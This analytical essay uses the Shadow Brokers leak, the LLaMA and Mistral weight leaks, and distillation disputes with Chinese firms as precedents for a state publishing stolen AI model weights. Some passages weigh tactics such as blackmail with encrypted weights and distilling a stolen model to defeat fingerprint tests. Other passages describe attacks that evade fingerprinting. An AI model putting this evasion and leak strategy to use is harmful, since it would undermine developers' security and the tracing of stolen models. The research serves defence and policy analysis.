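In August 2016, while the GRU was releasing the Democrats' emails, an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and computer networks. The leak is the closest precedent for publishing stolen model weights, because it let anyone use a rival's capability.

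The tools came from Tailored Access Operations, or TAO, the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks. Security companies already knew its work under the name Equation Group. Many of the tools were exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to get into a computer. An exploit is most valuable while the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw.

### From the auction to EternalBlue

The Shadow Brokers appeared on Twitter on 13 August 2016 and posted two sets of files, one that anyone could open and one that needed a password. In *Should the NSA Reveal Leaked Exploits?*, Lemos (2016) reports that the group promised to release the password if it received 1 million bitcoin, then worth about $580 million. Three days later, the auction had raised about $24, according to Fortune (2016). The following week, Fortune concluded that the group had apparently used the auction only to draw attention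 to the files.

The open set contained tools for breaking into firewalls, which filter a network's traffic. Many people at first doubted that the files were genuine, but they contained a code that also appears in material leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The newest files dated from 2013, and some of the tools had since lost their value. Lemos found that Cisco was still fixing one of the flaws the tools exploited but had fixed another in 2011, while Fortinet said the tools worked only on pre-2012 versions of its software.

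The Shadow Brokers could use the encrypted files as a threat. People around the world had already downloaded them, so the group could complete the release by posting the password, and nobody could stop it by seizing a server. A state could blackmail a model's owner in the same way, by posting the stolen weights in encrypted form and sending the owner a small piece to compare with its own copy.

On 31 October the group published a list of servers that the NSA had supposedly hacked. In January 2017 it offered a collection of Windows tools for sale, listed their names and announced its retirement. On 14 March Microsoft patched several flaws that those tools exploited. It did not say who had reported the flaws, but Schneier, in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (May 2017), says the NSA had alerted the company.

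The group returned on 8 April and released the password, partly in protest at President Trump's missile strike on a Syrian airfield that Russian forces also used. On 14 April, exactly a month after Microsoft's fix, it published the Windows tools, including an exploit called EternalBlue. Within two weeks, tools from this release had infected more than 200,000 computers.

In May the group advertised a monthly subscription to more stolen files. It threatened to publish data from banks and from foreign nuclear and missile programmes, but no such data has appeared in public. The group went quiet later that year.

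### Schneier's argument from motive

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. US prosecutors have charged no one with publishing the files, and the US government has never formally blamed another state for it.

Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, tried to identify the publisher from its behaviour. When the Shadow Brokers first appeared, he reasoned that somebody had stolen the files in 2013, kept them secret for three years and now wanted the world to know. In *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?* (May 2017), he argued that a whistleblower would have published sooner and chosen documents about what the NSA did and to whom. He thought criminals would have used the tools to make money, and amateurs who found them by chance would have been too afraid of the world's intelligence agencies to keep them for years.

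That left governments. Israel and France could have broken into the NSA's systems but would not have risked American anger, and North Korea and Iran probably lacked the skill. Schneier could think only of Russia and China. China was trying to improve relations with Washington at the time, so he guessed Russia.

Schneier recognised the difficulty that the tools were worth more as a secret, since Russia could have used them to break into other countries' networks and to spot NSA hackers in its own. He answered that a state would publish the tools once their intelligence value had fallen below the value of embarrassing their owner. That may have happened because the NSA had found out about the theft, which would have made the tools less useful against American targets. On this reading, the publisher was bragging that it had got far enough into US systems that it could give up a few old tools.

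This is plausible, but it assumes a three-year wait that may not have happened. The date of the newest file shows only the earliest that someone could have taken the collection. A person who found an old archive in 2016 and published it within weeks would have released files with the same dates. By the end of May, Schneier had become less confident too. He wrote that the group's indifference to secrecy pointed to someone who wasn't thinking strategically, perhaps a lone hacker, which did not fit the theory that a state was responsible.

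Schneier's reasoning also failed in a similar case. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing hacking tools from the CIA, and he guessed that Russia was behind that leak too, for much the same reasons. The source was Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer whom a jury convicted in 2022. According to prosecutors, he wanted revenge on the agency after disputes at work. An angry employee may do things that make no sense for a government, so the argument from motive is weakest where an insider could have taken the files.

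### A warning to Washington

Many of those who suspected Russia thought the first release was a warning. It came in August 2016, while the US government was deciding how to respond to the theft of the Democrats' emails. Snowden suggested that someone was showing they could prove the US was responsible for attacks launched from the server where the tools had been. Thomas Rid, a scholar of war studies, told Motherboard, a technology news site, that the release was a "huge middle finger at America". A senior US official compared it to the scene in *The Godfather* in which gangsters leave a severed horse's head in a man's bed.

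The NSA could have understood an anonymous warning even if the public didn't. The files included notes from the agency's own operations, so it could work out which servers the thief had reached, and perhaps who the thief was, without relying on the group's name.

Motherboard pointed out that the evidence for Russian involvement was only circumstantial. Any such warning also had no obvious effect. Obama's officials held back before the election, partly because they feared Russia might respond with something worse, but nothing public connects that fear to the Shadow Brokers. Obama punished Russia in December anyway. The most harmful files came out in April 2017, too late to deter him. Their release might have been punishment for the sanctions or for the strike on Syria, but if the theory can explain a release at almost any time, the timing is weak evidence for it.

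### The case for an insider

James Bamford, a journalist who has written several books about the NSA, suspected someone who worked there. The group wrote in bad English but made American cultural references. In April 2017 it also correctly named Jake Williams, a security expert who had written about the group on his company's blog, as a former member of TAO. Williams had never disclosed this, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation. An insider could easily have known it, but so could a foreign intelligence service with good enough access to the NSA.

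The files probably came from several places. The NSA's hackers launch attacks from outside servers and keep tools on them, and a foreign service could have found the firewall tools on one of those servers. But the April release included presentations and operational notes that Schneier thought the NSA would never have put on such a server, so someone must have either broken into the agency's internal network or carried the files out of it.

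At least two people are known to have taken files home. Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked with TAO, hoarded about 50 terabytes of NSA material. The FBI arrested him two weeks after the first release, but the Shadow Brokers kept posting while he was in custody. He received a nine-year sentence in 2019, although investigators never found proof that he had shared the material (Matishak, 2026, *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*). Nghia Hoang Pho, a TAO employee, pleaded guilty in 2017 to keeping secret files at home. American newspapers reported that Russian hackers were believed to have stolen files from his computer.

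Pho's case shows that a careless insider and a foreign state could both have been involved. David Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, said in 2019 that he doubted anyone except the Russians knew who was responsible, and that even Russia's involvement was uncertain.

More than ten years later, whoever published the tools has faced no public penalty. By contrast, few investigators believed Guccifer 2.0, the GRU's persona in the email releases, even for a day. This difference should encourage a state considering publishing model weights, especially since AI companies also have employees who could plausibly have taken the files. But the United States may have identified the Shadow Brokers and retaliated, both in secret.

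### The Chinese groups that kept quiet

At least two Chinese hacking groups had NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published any, and used them secretly. Security companies discovered this only years later.

In February 2021, the Israeli company Check Point reported that a Windows exploit used by APT31, a group linked to China, was a copy of an NSA exploit that dated from 2013 or earlier. According to Check Point's *Jian*, APT31 made its version in 2014 and was using it by 2015. The American arms maker Lockheed Martin caught the exploit and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017. Lockheed's report suggests that APT31 may have used an American tool against an American target.

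*The Story of Jian*, Check Point's full report (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), calls this a theft rather than an independent discovery of the same flaw. Check Point had evidence that APT31 worked from a sample of the NSA's program. The company suggested that the group captured the sample during an NSA attack on a Chinese network, during an NSA attack on another network the group was watching, or by breaking into the NSA's own infrastructure.

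Symantec, an American security company, had reported the other case in *Buckeye* in May 2019. The Buckeye group, also known as APT3, used a version of an NSA tool against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and attacked an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. The Shadow Brokers did not appear until that August and did not publish their version of the tool until April 2017. The group's version seemed newer than theirs, so it probably came from somewhere else.

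Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt the tool from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. Attackers also used the tool in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam in 2017. Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, and US prosecutors charged three alleged members that November, but someone kept using the tool until at least September 2018. Eric Chien, a director at Symantec, told CBS News it was surprising that the hackers had used it for two years "without anyone noticing". Symantec does not name countries, but SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* says researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security.

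Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, contrasts Chinese hackers who copied a tool with Russian hackers who published it, and says both were probably affiliated with their governments. The comparison is useful, but it isn't a clean test of how two states treat the same opportunity, because nobody has proved that the Shadow Brokers were Russian. The Chinese groups also seem to have had only a few of the NSA's tools, so they could not have caused a sensation by publishing them. Publishing would also have revealed that they could observe the NSA at work, an ability that may have been worth more to them than the tools.

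Using the tools in secret was also risky, because each attack gave a defender the chance to notice the exploit and report the flaw. This is how APT31's copy became useless. A state that runs a stolen model on its own computers takes much less risk, because its analysts can use the model without sending anything to an outsider's network. So secrecy should last longer with weights than it did with exploits.

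The Shadow Brokers also harmed the Chinese groups. Buckeye's tool relied on two Windows flaws, and Microsoft fixed one of them in March 2017. Similarly, a state that published stolen weights would take exclusivity away from any other state that had secretly stolen the same model.

### What the NSA lost

The NSA had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its hacking tools, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in *Malware Case Is Major Blow for the N.S.A* (pbokelly, 2017). Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, called the episode a "disaster" for the agency. The total is a poor measure of the loss, since some of the published tools were old and the agency had others. But the NSA had to assume that its targets could now recognise the published tools and perhaps find traces of past operations.

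In *NSA Morale* (2018), Schneier judged that the releases had hurt the agency far more than Snowden's leaks and expected recovery to take most of a decade. The Benton Institute's *Security Breach and Spilled Secrets Have Shaken the NSA to Its Core* (2017) reports that the *New York Times* investigation also found that the leak had damaged morale and slowed intelligence operations. Morale also suffered for other reasons, with staff complaining of low pay and of a reorganisation, begun in 2016, that split the people who wrote TAO's tools from those who used them. According to Matishak, the NSA reversed part of that reorganisation in July 2026 to speed up its operations.

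The agency also got much of the blame for what other people did with its tools. Two days after the WannaCry attack, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Vladimir Putin said that American intelligence services were the source of the virus. Antipov's 2026 Russian article *От создателей Stuxnet и WannaCry. АНБ возродило легендарное хакерское подразделение TAO* still calls TAO the creators of WannaCry in its headline, although TAO made only the exploit.

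An AI company would probably get similar treatment if criminals used its stolen model. Its name would appear in the news after each attack, while the thief remained anonymous. This would help a state that wanted the public to turn against the company.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017, four weeks after the release of EternalBlue. It locked the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom. According to Matishak, it hit 200,000 organisations in 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled about 19,000 appointments. Within hours, a British researcher found a way to stop the attack, which limited the damage.

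The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017 and charged a North Korean programmer the following year. The release had plainly helped the attackers, since earlier versions of WannaCry, which lacked EternalBlue, had reached only a handful of organisations in the spring of 2017. Schneier thought North Korea probably couldn't have stolen the NSA's tools itself, but within a month of the release it had used one of them in a worldwide attack.

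The attack also hit Russia hard. It infected about 1,000 computers at the Interior Ministry and disrupted MegaFon, one of the country's largest mobile operators. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, recorded more attacks in Russia on the first day than in any other country, though its figures may exaggerate Russia's share because it had many Russian customers.

On 27 June the GRU used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. The malware got in through Ukrainian accounting software and quickly spread abroad through companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the American drug maker Merck about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and in 2020 the United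 States charged officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 over NotPetya and other attacks.

Russian companies were again among the victims. The state oil company Rosneft reported a serious attack on its servers but kept producing oil by switching to a backup system. The steelmaker Evraz was also hit. Russia's military had written this malware for a particular target but could not keep it out of Russia. A state that published a model for anyone to use would have even less control over where it caused damage.

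Both attacks caused billions of dollars of damage, as Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) notes, but the release did not cause all of it. The GRU had attacked Ukraine's power grid before EternalBlue became public, and NotPetya could also spread in a way that worked even on computers with Microsoft's fix. Without the leak, the GRU could still have done serious harm in Ukraine, though probably less elsewhere.

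If Russia published the tools, the release may also have given its hackers cover. Before April 2017, anyone who used EternalBlue risked showing the NSA that they had stolen it. After the release, using it was no longer evidence of theft, because anyone could have downloaded it. A state that published stolen weights could benefit in a similar way, because its companies could openly build products on the model and say they had downloaded it like everyone else.

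### Patching and obsolescence

An exploit loses its value once the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix, which can take them years. Microsoft released its fix two months before WannaCry struck and more than three months before NotPetya, yet many organisations had not installed it. EternalBlue became much less useful against careful targets, including most of those that interest an intelligence agency, well before it stopped working on neglected computers. A published exploit can therefore remain very useful to criminals after it has become nearly worthless to spies.

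Nobody can patch published weights, so they lose value only as better models make their abilities ordinary. A company that wants the best coding assistant will switch when a better one appears, but a criminal who only needs a convincing fraudulent email can keep using the old model for years.

Hacking is a partial exception. A model that can find flaws in software is most dangerous while those flaws remain open, and defenders can run the same model to find and fix them. Software makers could thus make a published model less useful to attackers. But they would start at the same time as the attackers, whereas Microsoft had a month's head start. The NSA could also tell Microsoft which flaws to fix because each exploit relied on particular ones, while an AI developer could not list everything its model might help people do.

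The release also made the NSA's exploits less useful to the agency itself, which could no longer use them against anyone who had installed Microsoft's fixes. Publishing a rival's model weights would not have this effect, because the developer could go on using the model exactly as before.

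## The leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model

AI weights that a company meant to restrict ended up on the open internet in two well-documented cases, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model by the French company Mistral in January 2024. Anyone can now download far better models for free, but the two cases still show what people do with leaked weights and what the owner can do about it. No state is known to have been involved, and whoever posted the files seems to have wanted little more than to share them with other enthusiasts.

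### LLaMA's escape

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It published the code but gave the weights only to people it approved case by case, such as academics, officials and industry researchers, under a noncommercial licence. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta said these terms would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

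They held for a week, until a user of the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 3 March, as *Runaway LLaMA* describes. People who download a file through BitTorrent fetch pieces of it from one another, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. Two US senators complained that Meta's vetting appeared to have been minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but every approved researcher received a complete copy, and any one of them could pass it on.

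Meta did not deny the leak. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its copies, a total of 403 repositories. Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, publicised a takedown request and warned users not to upload the files.

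The sites that received takedown notices complied, but people had already been sharing the torrent for 17 days. The notices made LLaMA a little harder to find and reminded businesses that they had no right to use it. Even that is legally uncertain, because copyright normally protects the work of human authors, and a training run produces the weights.

### The models built on LLaMA

The best-known record of the following weeks is a memo by a Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May in Patel and Ahmad's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023).

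The original LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. On 13 March researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version that had. A programmer soon showed how to do similar training within hours on one gaming graphics card. He used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers that adjust them. People could share these adjustments without distributing Meta's files. By 18 March LLaMA was running at a useful speed on a MacBook with no separate graphics card. At the end of the month a group of universities released Vicuna, a chatbot that cost about $300 to train.

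University researchers could get LLaMA from Meta, so Alpaca and Vicuna might well have appeared without the leak. The leak mattered more for the hobbyists who ran these models and improved on them. Dependence on LLaMA began to ease quickly. On 28 March, the chip company Cerebras published language models that it had trained from scratch.

Sernau thought Meta was the one clear winner, because outsiders were improving its technology for free. Fortune (2023) reported that, soon after the leak, Meta said it would continue its open research. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, which most businesses could use for free. The leak may have encouraged that decision, but Meta had long published its research. Meta also earned its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving away a model, whereas a company that earns its money by selling access to its models would lose more.

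Meta followed Llama 2 with stronger versions in 2024, which kept developers interested. A state that published a stolen model could not follow it with a stronger version unless it stole that one too.

### Testing the Google memo

Sernau used the LLaMA leak to argue that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. He wrote that free models were improving in weeks and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He also thought very large models were slowing Google down, since developers could improve small ones much faster. If he was right, a state could seriously damage a leading company by publishing even a middling model.

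His evidence was weaker than it looked. In one test he cited, users preferred a LLaMA-based chatbot called Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. But people judging short conversations favour fluent answers, and fluency is easier to copy than the ability to solve hard problems. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March, eleven days after the leak. Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, disagreed with it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

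Sernau's main prediction did not hold up over the next two years. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $1 billion in 2023 and reached about $10 billion by June 2025. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025. Google's first chatbot, Bard, started badly, but by spring 2025 the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models in the world. Both companies achieved this with very large training runs.

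He was closer to the truth about prices. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for GPT-4 at its launch, and by August 2024 it charged $2.50 for a better model, GPT-4o. Free models contributed to that fall, as did cheaper computing and competition between the companies that sold access. Open models also reached the level of the original GPT-4. But the clearest example, Llama 3.1, came sixteen months after GPT-4, and it was a model with 405 billion weights trained by a rich company, Meta, rather than a small one adjusted by hobbyists.

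Free models therefore made older capabilities cheap, while customers kept paying for the newest. A state that published a model some way behind the frontier could likewise expect to hurt companies that sold models of that quality, but to do little harm to the leader.

### Mistral's "miqu"

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan. The files were quantised, meaning each weight was stored less precisely to save memory. Users noticed that the model used Mistral's prompt format and that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, the company's best model. Customers could reach Mistral Medium only through the company's servers. Some read the name as short for "Mistral quantized". VentureBeat reports that people were unsure whether an employee or customer had leaked the model or Mistral had done so itself for publicity.

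Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that the model was his company's. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and said Mistral had built the old model by further training Meta's Llama 2. He suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

In most early tests by users, miqu did at least as well as Mixtral, the best model Mistral had released openly, according to The Decoder. On one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4. Mistral still suffered no visible harm from the leak. Four weeks later it released a stronger model, Mistral Large, and by June investors valued the company at about $6 billion, up from about $2 billion in December. Some customers may have used miqu instead of paying Mistral, though miqu came without a licence.

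LLaMA was not the best model of its day, and GPT-4 was stronger than miqu, so nobody has yet seen what happens when the world's leading model becomes freely available against its owner's will. The leaks also gave no government reason to suspect a foreign rival, so they are weak evidence of how the United States would respond to a hostile release.

### Proving where a model came from

Mensch settled miqu's origin by admitting that it was a Mistral model. If a state published a model and disputed its origin, the owner would need proof.

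An owner can easily prove that unaltered files are its own by showing an independent examiner its copy, because billions of identical numbers cannot be a coincidence. If the owner gives each customer's copy a different watermark, a hidden mark added in advance, it can tell which copy leaked. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model had a watermark. A developer could also mark each copy in its own data centres differently and learn where a thief got in, though not who the thief was.

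A model is harder to trace once someone has trained it further or otherwise altered it. Researchers have developed fingerprinting for such cases, which looks for features that a model acquires in ordinary training and that remain in models derived from it.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for shared ancestry that pairs each internal unit in one model with the most similar unit in another. A model's units have no natural order, so two models that start training from different random numbers have no reason to put similar units in the same positions. If units keep matching those in the same position, the models almost certainly share an ancestor. The test also gives the exact probability that unrelated models would match this well by chance.

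They ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its ancestor's original training. The test also confirmed that miqu descended from Llama 2, but not that Mistral had adapted it.

A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that pairs the units twice, using two measurements of their activity. In related models, the two pairings agree even after shuffling. This test still worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch but, unlike the earlier one, it does not guarantee an exact probability of error.

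Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compare how models process text instead of comparing their weights. They feed each model 200 short texts and measure how much each layer changes the model's internal numbers. Their method correctly sorted 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. Three earlier methods also recognised the related pairs, but wrongly flagged 71 to 100 per cent of the unrelated ones as related. The researchers also trained models to escape detection. This worked on texts the attacker knew but failed on texts the owner kept secret, and stronger attempts made the models perform worse. However, the models they tested had at most 14 billion weights, and a state could attempt stronger attacks.

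These methods require access to the suspect model's weights or internal workings. Investigators have that access once a state has published the files, but if a company keeps its model on its own servers, they can only ask it questions and study the answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, choose 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model confidently gets wrong, because unrelated models are less likely to share mistakes than right answers. They detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unrelated ones. At that rate, a search through a thousand unrelated models would wrongly flag about ten. The researchers did not test deliberate evasion, and they warn against basing an accusation on the result alone.

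Other methods of this kind have done badly in later tests. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reported a high detection rate and almost no false positives on about 700 models, but when Zhang and colleagues retested the method on their own set, it found only 7.1 per cent of related pairs at the same 1 per cent error rate. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) showed how a dishonest host could evade ten such schemes, eight of them every time.

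### What a state could still deny

Companies have already disputed fingerprint evidence in public. In July 2025 an anonymous author claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the evidence was an Alibaba copyright line in Huawei's code and a correlation of 0.927 between parts of the two models. Huawei said it had developed the model independently, as The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports.

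On 1 January 2026 the head of a South Korean start-up, Sionic AI, accused another Korean company, Upstage, of building its Solar model on one by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage rejected the claim, and Digital Today reports that many AI specialists were also unpersuaded. The accusation relied on a similarity of 0.99 between certain weights in the two models. Sionic AI's later *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains that these weights are mostly positive and close together in many models, so even unrelated models can score very high. Such mistakes would help a state dismiss a sound accusation as another false alarm.

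A state that published stolen weights, though, would gain little from disputing whose model it was. The owner could prove the model was its own to any competent examiner, and a state that wanted people to use the model would want them to know it was real. The state would instead deny having stolen and posted the files. Fingerprinting cannot disprove that denial, because it identifies the model the weights came from but not who copied them.

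Fingerprinting could still expose a state that used the model before publishing it. If one of its companies had already released a product built on the stolen weights, investigators could show that the company had them before the public did. The state could avoid this by having the company distil the stolen model into a new one. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because its weights started from a separate set of random numbers. Their tests would therefore find no connection.

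## Chinese open-weight models trained on the outputs of US models

A company can distil a rival's model by training its own model on the rival model's answers, so it doesn't need the weights. US agencies and AI companies accuse Chinese firms of doing this to American models on a huge scale. Several of those firms also publish the weights of their own models. If the accusations are right, some of the capability of restricted US models already reaches the public this way, without anyone stealing their weights or leaking them anonymously.

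### How distillation works

Distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, such as programming problems, and keeps the good answers, along with the teacher's written reasoning where it can get it. It then adjusts the student's weights so that the student gives a higher probability to each piece of text in those answers. After enough examples, the student also handles new questions more like the teacher would. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers, then train the student to produce more like those that score well.

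Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. With language models, distillation now mostly means using one model to write training data for another, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

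Unlike a thief who takes the weights, a distiller has only a record of the model's answers to certain questions. It still needs a capable model of its own to train on those answers, and building one takes chips, skilled staff and trillions of words of other text. Toner therefore describes distillation as a way to speed up or skip parts of a model's development, and says nobody can steal a whole model with it. But a distiller can repeat the process whenever the owner releases a better model, while a thief would have to break in again.

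If the distiller publishes the student's weights, people who never had access to the teacher can run, adapt or distil the student. The teacher's owner can ban the distiller's accounts but has no control over those people. The student refuses harmful requests only if its developer trains it to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation could help a student acquire dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either.

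### The accusations

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of distilling American models. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says the six companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, from versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and says it likely took place "with Chinese government awareness".

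The advisory says that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 with data from Claude Fable 5, and that Alibaba used several Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models. It also calls DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

Some of these details cannot be right. The advisory lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out later, in August and September 2025. R1 appeared in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions and got the dates wrong. The mistake does little to clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's finer details.

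Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations of any company. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Fortune (2026) reported. In a June letter to US senators, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million in just over six weeks, according to Euronext. Its September report covers seven companies. It leaves out StepFun, which the agencies had named, and adds the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime. For five of the seven, Anthropic gave a count of exchanges over a stated period in 2026:

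| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

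These figures overstate the amount of training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

Outsiders cannot check the counts, which come from Anthropic's own records. Fingerprinting tests cannot confirm the distillation either, because they can trace a copied model but treat a distilled one as unrelated. Anthropic also stands to benefit, since it wants the government to penalise companies that compete with it. Google and OpenAI have reported similar campaigns against their models, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the problem. The government's advisory is less independent confirmation, because OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed hard for the investigation,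 according to Caixin Global (2026). The Moonshot section of Anthropic's report mentions Anthropic's Opus models but not Fable 5, so the claim that Fable 5 helped to train Kimi K3 rests on the agencies' statements.

### The replies

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the accusations in June. It gave no immediate reply in September either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). When US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

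The ministry made much the same argument on 9 September. Its statement, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), says the charges have no basis in fact or law, calls distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and says US companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also threatens countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that Beijing did not address the allegations against individual companies. The ministry spent most of its statement defending distillation, which it would hardly need to do if it were confident that none had taken place.

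Distillation is common. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. In July Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter asking policymakers not to confuse normal model development with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. Caixin Global reports that Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, two and a half weeks later and highlighted its use of distillation.

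The dispute is mainly about permission. Google owns the models it distils, and American companies can distil DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3 because both were released under licences that allow broad use and modification. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all regard the Chinese campaigns as breaches of their terms of service. It is less clear whether a breach of contract amounts to theft. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that US companies had lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The accusers' moral case is also weaker because American companies trained their models on a great deal of other people's writing without permission. Fortune noted that Anthropic had agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

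Researchers also disagree with the agencies about how much distillation explains Chinese developers' ability to follow American companies so closely. Toner thinks it clearly helps but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason. She points to Chinese researchers' inventiveness and to other ways of obtaining trade secrets, such as hacking and hiring. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the benefit.

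The amount of text alone does not show how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Billions of tokens are a tiny share of the trillions of words in a frontier model's training data, but developers use distilled answers late in training, when a modest number of good examples can greatly improve reasoning. The gap between US and Chinese models is more informative. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, and the usual Silicon Valley estimate in August 2026 was about six. These are rough figures from different sources, but if distillation grew as fast as Anthropic's counts suggest while the gap barely changed, it has probably helped Chinese companies keep pace with US models more than it has helped them catch up.

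### Why Chinese companies publish their models

Chinese developers have good commercial reasons to publish their weights. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), publishing brings credibility among researchers abroad, and once some companies do it, others feel pressure to follow. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, yet Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

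US chip controls give Chinese start-ups another reason to publish their weights. A start-up without enough chips to both serve many customers and train its next model can publish the current one and let other people run it on their own hardware. The attention this brings helps it find investors and staff, as Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot also seeks a share of the revenue from other companies that host its models.

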